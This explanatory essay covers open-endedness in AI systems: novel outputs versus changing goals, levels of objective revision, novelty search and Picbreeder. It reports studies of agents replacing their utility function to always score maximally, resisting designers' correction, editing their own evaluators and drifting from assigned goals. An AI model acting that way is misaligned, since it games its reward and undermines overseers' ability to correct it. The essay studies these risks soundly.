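# Open-endedness in what a system produces and open-endedness in its own goals

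## What is the difference between open-ended outputs and open-ended goals?

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new things instead of settling on a final result. Biological evolution is the usual example. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) compares evolution to a single computer program that began with one cell billions of years ago and is still running. By contrast, most programs that people write to imitate evolution converge on a solution or get stuck after a couple of days. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated organisms and worlds, have worked on this problem for decades, and machine-learning researchers now work on it too.

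A system can be called open-ended because it keeps producing new things or because it keeps changing its own goals, and it can do one without the other.

The difference shows up in an imaginary restaurant where the owner asks the cook for a new soup every week and judges each soup by the share of bowls that come back empty. The kitchen is the *system*, and each soup is an *artifact*, something the system produces and an observer can examine. The share of empty bowls is the *objective*, the standard for judging the soups. "Goal" usually means the same thing. The cook is an *agent*, a system that chooses its actions to pursue an objective. When the agent is a computer program, the objective is often a *reward*, a number that training pushes the program to increase.

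If the cook keeps inventing new soups for years while the owner keeps judging them by how many bowls come back empty, the kitchen has *artifact open-endedness* under a fixed goal. It has *goal open-endedness* if the cook loses interest in empty bowls and starts judging soups by how few ingredients they need, then by colour, then by some quality the guests have no word for. The soups made under these changing goals may be excellent or inedible.

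The owner is worried about what AI researchers call *alignment*, the fit between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. A fixed objective does not guarantee alignment. A cook whose objective is empty bowls can achieve it by relying on salt and cream, without feeding people the way the owner intended. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the term "objective closure" for a reward that does not change in response to the system's own operation. It treats this as a weakness of current methods, which train language models against a frozen model of human preferences. Still, people chose that frozen objective and can inspect it, and neither is guaranteed for an objective that the system has rewritten.

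### Novel and learnable, to a particular observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Later papers have both adopted and criticized this definition.

The observer has a predictor that uses the first t artifacts to predict a later artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is. Because artifacts may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], which is the average loss over many identical copies of the system.

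*Novelty* requires that for every t and every later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stopped learning today would always find a later artifact that is harder to predict. *Learnability* requires that a longer history gives a better prediction of any artifact T, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] for all history lengths t < t′ < T.

Back in the restaurant, let the observer be a regular guest who tries to guess the ingredients of future soups, and let the loss be the number of wrong guesses. These figures are invented:

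| Soups tasted so far | Expected loss, soup 20 | Expected loss, soup 50 | Expected loss, soup 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | already served | 1 | 4 |

After ten soups the guest expects 2 mistakes on soup 20 and 5 on soup 50, so the loss rises along the row, as novelty requires. After thirty more soups, the expected loss on soup 50 has dropped from 5 to 1, and this fall down the column is learnability. The definition requires the same pattern for every t and every T, so a single soup that forty earlier soups predict no better than ten would violate it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the learnability condition is strict and suggest a weaker one, which requires only that a longer history be unlikely to leave the prediction as bad or worse. The novelty condition is more lenient than it looks. The loss must keep rising, but one that rose forever from 5 towards 6 would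 satisfy the formula.

The standard example of why both are needed involves a television. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers trained agents whose only reward was the error in their own predictions. They put a television in a simulated maze, and it changed channels at random whenever the agent took a certain action. Even an agent with a perfect model of the maze would keep earning reward from the screen, because randomness keeps producing errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains this trap as a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing itself that no amount of data removes.

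Suppose a television shows pure noise, with each pixel equally likely to be black or white. The best possible prediction is fifty-fifty, which gives a loss of one bit per pixel on the usual logarithmic scale. The loss is the same on frames 20, 50 and 50,000. The observer learns at the start that the screen is random, but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television does not meet the novelty condition.

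If someone with a remote control occasionally switches to a channel with its own new, arbitrary pattern, each switch can bring a surprise, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. If the expected loss on channel 50 was 5 after watching ten channels, it is still 5 after watching forty, so this television fails on learnability.

In less artificial systems too, more novelty does not always bring more accumulation. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents that leave artifacts other agents can find and extend. Its "Creative" condition produced the most complex artifacts (average score 0.73), but only a modest share of them were highly novel. Two other conditions had higher novelty rates but lower complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60), close to the 0.60 of an "Inert" condition. *TerraLingua* attributes their extra novelty to noisier generation.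 These results parallel the television example but do not directly test the definition, because complexity and depth of lineage are different measures from an observer's prediction loss.

### How much depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs surprising and gets better at anticipating them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which may find every design new but cannot learn the principles behind them, or for an alien with vast knowledge of flight, who finds the designs easy to understand and unsurprising.

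The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of observer because it determines which features of an artifact count. For example, a research student following another laboratory's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the fonts. The loss therefore stands in for "interestingness", a word the definition doesn't use. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them.

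*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that this definition is subjective and adopts it anyway. Stanley and colleagues had already argued that some subjectivity is unavoidable, since gears on a bicycle look like an innovation only in a world with hills, and only to people who want to climb them. Hughes and colleagues reply that once someone names the observer, the claim can be measured by testing, for example, how well people can predict the system. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. The choice of observer also matters in practice, because a system whose inventions outgrow human understanding stops being open-ended for people, even if a better-equipped observer could still learn from it.

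Every real observer watches for a limited time, so the definition has a finite version with a stated time horizon as well as an infinite one. None of the working systems that people have applied the definition to is known to satisfy more than the finite version.

### Where the goals come in

This definition does not include the system's goals. The loss measures the observer's prediction errors, not the system's progress towards a goal. The guest's wrong guesses, for example, don't affect how the owner judges a soup. A system could meet the definition while pursuing one objective forever, a different one every day, or none.

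AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, is the first example of an open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues give. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that training produced. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple reward, which is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program first learned to imitate human moves from 30 million positions, then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward stayed the same throughout this second stage, even as the opponents changed. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same reward scheme and added a 0 for draws, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

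Human experts found AlphaGo's play novel. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* singles out move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol as knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. People also learned from such programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites work showing more innovative openings and better moves in human games between 2018 and 2021. This is good evidence that people can learn from finished programs, but it doesn't meet the formal test, which would need an observer to follow the training policy by policy and predict the next one. Go is also a finite game in which perfect play exists, and an oracle who knew perfect play would find nothing novel in any of these policies, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaGo shows that a fixed goal can yield a long run of inventions that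 instruct human experts, but not that the run would never end.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival definition that puts goals at the centre. It starts from a process that emits "tokens", which may be anything. An observer considers the process open-ended if, at every point in time, a token that the observer counts as new is still to come. The number of distinct tokens therefore has no limit. This condition does not require learnability, so the television with the remote control would pass if the observer counted each channel as new.

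They then apply the idea to goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal along with their observations and earn reward according to how well they meet it. Their learning problem is open-ended if an open-ended process supplies the goals. Here the novelty is in what the agent has to achieve, whereas Hughes and colleagues looked for it in what the agent makes.

A naive observer would have to accept "count to 1", "count to 2", "count to 3" and so on as open-ended, because it is an endless series of distinct goals. Sigaud and colleagues suggest either a more demanding observer or a process that also generates new *spaces* of goals, so a robot that has been pursuing higher speeds might move on to building towers. They also treat the number of goals and their origin as separate questions. Goals may come from the environment, from other people or from the agent itself, and an agent that sets its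 own goals is called "autotelic". Being autotelic does not make an agent open-ended, because it may draw on the same limited set of goals for ever.

Something close to that happened in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which put a language-model agent in an open-ended environment and had it generate its own goals. The agent kept producing tasks it had already set itself. According to the paper, this happened because such models are trained to solve single, well-defined problems, and training them for this purpose should help. The result therefore reveals little about what self-chosen goals could achieve at their best, but it is a real case of goals varying while the output becomes repetitive.

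The two properties now give four combinations:

| | Artifacts stay novel and learnable | Artifacts run out of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed goal** | AlphaGo, for human experts and over the span of its training (Hughes and colleagues) | An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that converges on one solution (Stanley and colleagues) |
| **Changing goals** | Invented: a cook who adopts a new standard each season and whose soups go on surprising and teaching the guests | An agent that sets its own tasks and repeats them (*LLM Agents Beyond Utility*) |

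Neither property implies the other, at least over a limited time. What happens as the time grows is much less clear.

### The central question and three answers

A system might be able to keep producing new things indefinitely while pursuing a fixed goal set by people, or sustained novelty might eventually require it to change its goals. If a fixed goal is enough, people could choose that goal carefully and keep it. If it isn't, every such system would eventually have to drop or rewrite the goal people gave it, and alignment would depend on how it did so.

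Some researchers hold that a system with a fixed goal can produce open-ended outputs. AlphaGo is one example, and a common proposal is to make interestingness or learnability itself the fixed goal. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) give a clearer example in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent gets better at anything. They instead measure the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level, which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing the average bit-equivalent of its rewards in proportion to time.

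Zhu and Van Roy's example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each has a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them, receiving the sum of their values plus some noise. Only about one switch in six is worth turning on, so an agent that knows none of the values does best to leave them all off. Each value it learns raises its expected reward by about 0.08 on average. The reward rule never changes, and there is always more to learn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent can keep learning at a steady rate if it gradually widens the range of switches it considers, so a fixed reward can sustain endless useful learning. But the example shows little open-endedness in the sense of invention, because the endless supply of things to learn is built into the environment, every discovery is one more switch of the same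 sort, and the designers had to provide the schedule for widening the search.

Others answer that goals must change. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) draw on the history of concepts. Entropy and the gene proved their worth through theories and experiments that nobody could have framed without them, rather than by scoring well on an existing measure. Cao and Yang argue that a fixed evaluator cannot reliably judge such a concept when it first appears, and conclude that a system's targets and standards of success should both stay open to revision. But they also offer a test for a worthwhile concept: it must shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own statement, and make some unsolvable problems solvable. A defender of fixed goals could reasonably reply that this test could stay the same while the family of problems grows. The problems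 that would show a concept's worth may not exist yet, so the disagreement is then about whether a system with a fixed standard can wait for them before judging the concept.

On the third view, the environment sets the limit, and the argument over goals is largely irrelevant. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network, and increasing either one helped. The row of switches also supports this view, because an agent that confines itself to any fixed number of them soon runs out of things to learn from them. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) starts from the opposite side but ends up near this position. It argues that an open-ended intelligence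 must outgrow any fixed framework, but it grants that no finite system can be an unlimited source of novelty by itself, so the novelty may have to come from outside. This evidence shows that a poor environment is enough to stop invention, just as a kitchen with six ingredients, each either used or left out, can make only 63 soups whatever the cook's goal. It doesn't show whether a rich environment is enough to sustain invention under a single goal.

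## At which levels can a system's objectives change?

"Goal" can mean several things, which makes it hard to settle whether an inventive system must change its goals. One program may contain a task for this week, a formula for scoring the results, a procedure for improving that formula and a rule for deciding which improvements to keep. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

A hypothetical program designs batteries for a company with electric delivery vans. It proposes recipes for battery cells, a laboratory builds and tests the promising ones, and the program uses the results to propose more.

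### A ladder of four levels

The lowest level is the *current task*. This week the program looks for a battery cell that works at −20 °C, and next week it will work on faster charging. It picks the task with the largest predicted increase in its score, and the scoring formula stays the same.

That formula, the *reward function*, is one level up. Suppose it starts by giving a cell one point for each watt-hour it stores per kilogram. Cell A stores 300 and survives 400 charges, while cell B stores 250 and survives 1,500, so A wins by 300 points to 250. Then the program changes the formula to add a point for every ten charges a cell survives, and B wins by 400 to 340. This is *goal revision*, a change to the scoring rule. Moving from cold weather to fast charging was not goal revision, because the rule stayed the same while the task it favoured changed. Some programs draw their goals from a set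 instead of using one formula, and that set is also at this level. Allowing the battery program to aim for recyclable cells, for example, would enlarge its space of goals.

Above the reward function is the *improvement procedure*, which proposes changes to the levels below. At first it might look at the ten worst cells and suggest a penalty for whatever they have in common. Later it might compare failures across families of chemistry. The procedure determines which new reward functions the program considers, though it isn't itself an objective. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a similar division for robots, between "capability-level" updates to the parts that carry out a task and "meta-level" updates to the improvement procedure. A test can score a robot's performance directly, but an improvement procedure only through the robots it produces. The battery company might therefore need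 several rounds of disappointing cells to find out that a new procedure is worse than the old one.

The *selection rule* at the top level determines which changes the program keeps, and the human or automatic component that applies it is the *evaluator*. The program keeps a new reward function only if the resulting cells deliver more energy per kilogram over their lifetime. Cell A delivers 300 × 400 watt-hours per kilogram, or 120 kilowatt-hours, and cell B delivers 375 kilowatt-hours, so the program keeps the revised reward function. The selection rule is a *meta-objective*, a higher-level standard by which a system generates, chooses or keeps its lower-level goals.

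Now suppose someone changes the selection rule to count only the first year, in which a van charges 300 times. A delivers 90 kilowatt-hours and B delivers 75, so the program goes back to its original reward. The cells behave as before, but editing the selection rule at the top level has reversed a decision at a lower level. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests detecting this by scoring the same candidates again under different versions of the evaluator. If the ranking changes, as it does for A and B, the difference must come from the evaluator.

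| Level | Example of a change | What stays fixed above it | Who can edit it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current task | From cold weather to fast charging | Reward function, improvement procedure, selection rule | The program, at any time |
| Reward function or space of goals | Adding points for long life | Improvement procedure, selection rule | The program, through its improvement procedure |
| Improvement procedure | Comparing whole families of failures | Selection rule | The program, if engineers leave this code open to it |
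| Selection rule | From whole-life energy to first-year energy | Nothing in the program | The company's engineers |

The entry in the last column is a design choice, and it can vary within a single system. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a real system much like the battery designer. Scientists give it a high-level goal. An outer loop of language-model agents proposes new objectives and turns them into scoring programs, and an inner loop searches for candidates that score well. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists help analyse results and choose the next objectives. In "semi-pilot" mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in "autopilot" mode, the agents do both jobs alone.

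For antibiotics, SAGA started with two objectives, high potency and low toxicity, and a requirement to avoid known structures. When Du and colleagues froze these objectives, the optimiser raised predicted activity but produced molecules that looked much less like usable drugs. In autopilot mode, the agents found that many top-scoring molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down easily. They added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness, and more molecules then passed the researchers' chosen evaluations. This comparison used computed scores, but the researchers also tested 28 SAGA molecules in the laboratory. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a helper compound, and one of these also showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. The reward function changed repeatedly during this work, but the high-level goal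 and the researchers' evaluations did not.

### Why the level has to be named

The battery designer changes its goals every time it moves to a new task if tasks count as goals, but it may go years without changing them if only the selection rule counts. Some claims in the research literature seem to conflict because they, too, refer to goals at different levels.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) presents a framework for the "open-ended evolution of agent objectives". The reward programs do evolve, but one could also accurately say that the framework's objective never changes, because a fixed rule determines which rewards are kept. The rule keeps a reward only if the agent that trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent and than random behaviour.

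*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines open-endedness as continual invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end", but scores its self-improving programs with a fixed evaluator. These are consistent if the definition is about what the program tries to change, since its first instruction is to modify any part of its code, without specifying an improvement. If the definition were about the evaluator, it would exclude the paper's own system, and also AlphaGo, whose reward for winning never changed.

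People who say fixed goals are enough and people who say goals must change could therefore both cite *Habitats* as evidence. They would still disagree about whether the selection rule, at the top level, must eventually change too.

### The regress

A rule for revising goals is itself a standard, and it may be a bad one. The battery company could add a program that updates the selection rule every year to reduce complaints from drivers. But "fewest complaints" would then be the top standard, and drivers may never complain about a slowly leaking cell. Adding another program to correct this one would raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues make this point about improvement procedures, where each added level moves the limitation upward and leads to an "infinite regress of meta-levels". No real program can have infinitely many levels, so either some level stays fixed or the top level must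 be able to edit itself.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) keeps the top level fixed. Its self-improving system has a sealed evaluator, a held-out set of tasks and a release rule, and no improvement procedure may modify any of them. Otherwise the system could raise its score by editing the measurement, just as a battery designer with access to the lifetime calculation could "improve" every cell by entering a higher number of charges. The drawback is that if the engineers wrote a bad rule, the system cannot repair it. *Who Improves the Robot?* allows for changes to the component that verifies the robot's improvements.

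*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the classic theoretical design for a program that can edit itself at every level. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites, but it must first prove that making the change now has higher expected utility than leaving its code alone. The proof accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later if the code is left alone, and for any later rewrites that the change would affect. The machine therefore needs no separate test for each level, and in Schmidhuber's words the meta-levels are "collapsed into one".

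The proof still relies on a standard, the machine's current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes a later statement by Schmidhuber that even a rewrite of the utility function must first prove useful "according to the present utility function". A Gödel machine also has to pass up every improvement it cannot prove useful. Zhang and colleagues consider the approach impractical for real-world settings, and their own system uses tests instead of proofs.

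Whether a system judges an edit by its old standard or its new one makes a great difference. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that choose their next utility function along with each action. In one example, an agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for playing chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

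Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, and honest play earns 0.5 per step. These figures are invented. Honest play is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the new function. It values the edit at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and makes it.
- A "realistic" agent judges by its current function and foresees that its future self will stop trying to win. If careless play earns 0.1 per step, the edit is worth only 1, and the agent declines it.
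- An "ignorant" agent also judges by its current function, but assumes that its future self will go on playing as before. It values both options at 5, so it may make the edit by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only changes to itself that are harmless as judged by its original utility function. If that function was wrong, the agent will also resist designers who try to correct it. SAGA's success is consistent with this result, because the scoring programs that SAGA rewrites serve a goal that people set above them. An agent can have good reasons to revise its lower-level objectives while protecting its highest one.

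The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit to itself will do, and a program that designs batteries would not know this. Suppose its selection rule depends on a lifetime test that takes months, and the program finds a quick prediction that has matched the test for every cell so far. Switching to the prediction looks like an improvement under the existing rule. But the program would then use the prediction to judge its next edit, and the prediction may be wrong about a new chemistry. A series of such edits could move the selection rule far from the original, even if each edit looked reasonable at the time.

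Zhang and colleagues point out that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware. But this offers little reassurance that its goals will stay fixed, since the same computer can run a program that maximises battery life or one that minimises it. A fixed level can keep a system's goal from changing only if it includes the standard for choosing between such programs.

### Incentives that nobody wrote

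A person or program can find and edit each level of the ladder. But a search may also produce agents that learn, and the goals those agents come to pursue may not be written down anywhere. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three possible meanings of "the goal" of such a search.

The *ideal objective* is what the designer has in mind, including things too obvious to mention. The battery company wants vans that are cheap to run and don't catch fire. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the designer codes into the search, such as the reward function and selection rule. In an ordinary search, these usually translate the ideal objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, they are more often a guess about what conditions will lead to good inventions, so the designer has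 less direct control. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy.

*Agent incentives* are what the agents produced by the search in effect pursue. Suppose the battery program trains smaller design agents, and in the early tests thick electrodes happen to coincide with high scores. An agent may learn to seek thick electrodes for their own sake and keep choosing them for a new chemistry in which thin ones work better. Its incentive now differs from the reward function, though nobody has edited either. If the agent keeps learning from a different batch of cells, its incentive may also change without any edit.

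Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, where the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. Hunger helped our ancestors do this, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Birth control also lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex without reproducing. The incentive has stayed the same, but people's behavior has diverged from it. A designer might object if a system diverged from its objective in this way. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard the human case as simply a failure, because they think much of what people value, including art and justice, depends on our not devoting everything to reproduction.

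Hunger may not have changed much, so this example mostly shows an old incentive in a new environment. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tests whether language-model agents change what they pursue while their written goal stays the same. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, and received messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The other models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and could see its history. In this setting, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash began to drift too. Across all the experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

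It is less clear that the agents had adopted a new goal. In related tests, many recognised that they should be maximising profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, though it could also be poor execution of an unchanged goal. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently when told more clearly to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, so at least some of the apparent drift came from an ambiguous prompt. Engineers can check whether a reward function has changed by reading it, but they have to infer an agent's incentives from behaviour that may have more than one explanation.

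## Do misleading objectives force an inventive system to give up fixed goals?

Even when engineers can keep a system's goal fixed, they may have a reason not to, because pursuing a goal directly can stop a system from reaching it. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued this since 2008, and their argument is now central to research on open-endedness.

### How an objective misleads a search

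A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers as they pull them apart. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, point out that escaping requires first pushing the fingers together, which seems to make things worse. If someone scored each move by how far apart it left the fingers, pulling would fail despite scoring better than pushing. An objective like this is *deceptive*, because its score rises along paths that lead away from the goal. The *stepping stones* are the intermediate states on a path that does reach the goal.

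An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one by how close it comes to the goal, and makes altered copies of the best. This works if each intermediate design, or stepping stone, scores higher than the last. But stepping stones often look nothing like what they lead to. Lehman and Stanley note in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that humans look little like their flatworm ancestors. A breeder who wanted people and kept choosing the most human-looking worms would probably have failed. Lehman and Stanley expect this problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues without anyone trying to invent it.

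Lehman and Stanley also conclude that an inventive system should have no fixed goal. Evolution, mathematics, art and technology keep producing new things, and none of them has a single final objective. They argue that a fixed goal would end this, because the search gets stuck if the goal is deceptive, and otherwise innovation stops once the search reaches the goal. Their experiments support this conclusion much less well than the narrower claim that a particular objective misleads a search.

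### Searching for novelty instead

Their alternative, *novelty search*, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It needs a *behaviour descriptor*, the list of features by which the algorithm decides whether two candidates differ. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot ends up. The algorithm compares each new robot with the current population and with an *archive* of past robots that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest of these neighbours:

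ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot's behaviour, μ₁ is the behaviour of its nearest neighbour, μ₂ that of the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley call this average "sparseness" because it is high in regions that few robots have visited. The highest-scoring robots reproduce, and any robot that scores above a set threshold joins the archive.

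Novelty search scores a robot by its average distance from the k nearest points where other robots have stopped. Suppose k is 3 and robot A stops 20 units from the goal, in a dead end where many robots have stopped before. The nearest three are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so A's novelty is 2. Suppose robot B stops in an empty corridor 90 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are 10, 14 and 18 units away, so its novelty is 14. An algorithm that rewards closeness to the goal would keep A, while novelty search would keep B, which is better if the only route to the goal runs through that corridor. As more robots stop in the corridor, the score for stopping there falls and the search moves to other places.

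In the main experiment, the simulated robot has six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that show the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering. An algorithm called NEAT evolves the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding parts. There were two mazes, both with dead ends that lead towards the goal. In the harder one, the search has to pass through robots that finish much farther from the goal before it can find one that gets there. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times on each maze with each of three scores, and kept all other settings the same:

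| What the score rewards | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40, after 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40, after 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing robots at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes instead of three, which makes no difference to the result.)

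They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when the score rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from rewarding distance travelled 6.8 metres. Rewarding distance can mislead the search because an early robot can score well by falling forwards. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

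Novelty search has limits too. Lehman and Stanley later compared the same three kinds of score on 360 randomly generated mazes, evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the others, but all three did worse as the mazes became more complex, and none reliably solved many of those whose shortest route was longer than 80 squares. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reported a similar decline. With its settings tuned for each maze, novelty search solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24. Ignoring a goal can therefore work better than pursuing it directly, but it isn't a dependable way to reach a specific, difficult goal.

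### What Picbreeder showed

Much of the evidence for the broader conclusion comes from a website where visitors breed pictures, described in *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011). A small network draws each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. The visitor sees a set of pictures, picks the most appealing, and gets a new set of mutated copies. Visitors can publish a picture, and others can continue breeding from it. By 2011 they had published over 7,000 pictures, including recognisable faces, cars and butterflies.

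The ancestors of these pictures often looked like something else. According to an article published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Stanley once started with a picture of an alien face. Its round eyes happened to drift down until they looked like wheels, and he went on to breed a picture of a sports car.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search could find such pictures on purpose. They took six pictures from the site and ran the same algorithm with a new score, which rewarded similarity to the chosen picture. They made 20 attempts at each, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15 and up to 30,000 generations:

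| Target picture | Generations people originally needed | Successful runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would do even worse. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search using a perfect measure of likeness to a skull would have discarded them all. The successful runs also needed networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals to draw the two simplest pictures, because the search had built up the likeness piece by piece.

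But on Picbreeder, any picture that somebody liked counted as a success, while the automated search had to find one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the site produced the skull only once, and even call breeding it again from scratch "virtually impossible" for a person. They answer that the steady supply of interesting pictures matters more than any single one, which is a fair description of open-ended invention. It also means the experiment shows that a search is more likely to find something good if many different results would count, not that people without a goal are better at finding skulls.

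The failures also depended on the search method. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the strengths of the connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) review later attempts to recreate Picbreeder images in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. They report that evolution towards a single target still fails, but that adding *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a varied collection of good results, helps. Gradient descent, which adjusts all the connections at once in whichever direction improves the score, works well if the network's structure is set in advance.

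Even so, the route to a picture may affect how useful it is afterwards. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the project page for Earle and colleagues' work, compares networks that draw skulls. Changing a single connection in the network that people bred can open the mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes to the one trained by gradient descent wreck the skull. This supports Woolley and Stanley's claim that direct pursuit of a target can leave a poor starting point for further invention, though the comparison covers only a few networks and a single image.

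### Does a misleading score rule out a fixed goal?

In the maze experiments, the researchers kept their original goal of finding a robot that could reach the end of the maze. Novelty replaced the reward function, but the program still checked whether each robot reached the end, since otherwise it would have had no rule for when to stop. The results therefore show that a test can be good for recognizing a solution but bad for measuring progress towards one.

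Researchers could also have kept the goal and improved the measure of progress toward it. The maze score used the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored the walls, so measuring distance along the corridors would have removed much of the deception. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) defends the original design, arguing that the maze stands for problems whose stepping stones nobody knows, which is the usual situation. That is a good reason to explore widely, but not to drop the test for success.

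A fixed rule need not have an end point. Lehman and Stanley's claim that a fixed goal must either mislead the search or stop guiding it once reached overlooks this, because it treats a goal as a destination, like the end of a maze. Natural evolution, their main example, has kept the same requirement, reproduction, throughout, and they themselves suggest describing it as a process that finds many different ways of meeting one minimal criterion. Evolution is therefore good evidence that invention can do without a final target, but it also suggests that one unchanging rule can accompany an enormous variety of inventions.

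Novelty search seems to be another example, because its formula stays the same throughout. Lehman and Stanley respond to the objection that novelty is "just a special kind of objective". They say that researchers in their field use "objective" to mean a description of where the search should go. Novelty doesn't favour any particular region, and what it rewards depends on what the search has already found. They argue that using one word for both would hide an important difference. They are right about the difference, but it is between a fixed target and a fixed rule. Everything they say about targets is compatible with people choosing a system's rule once and keeping it.

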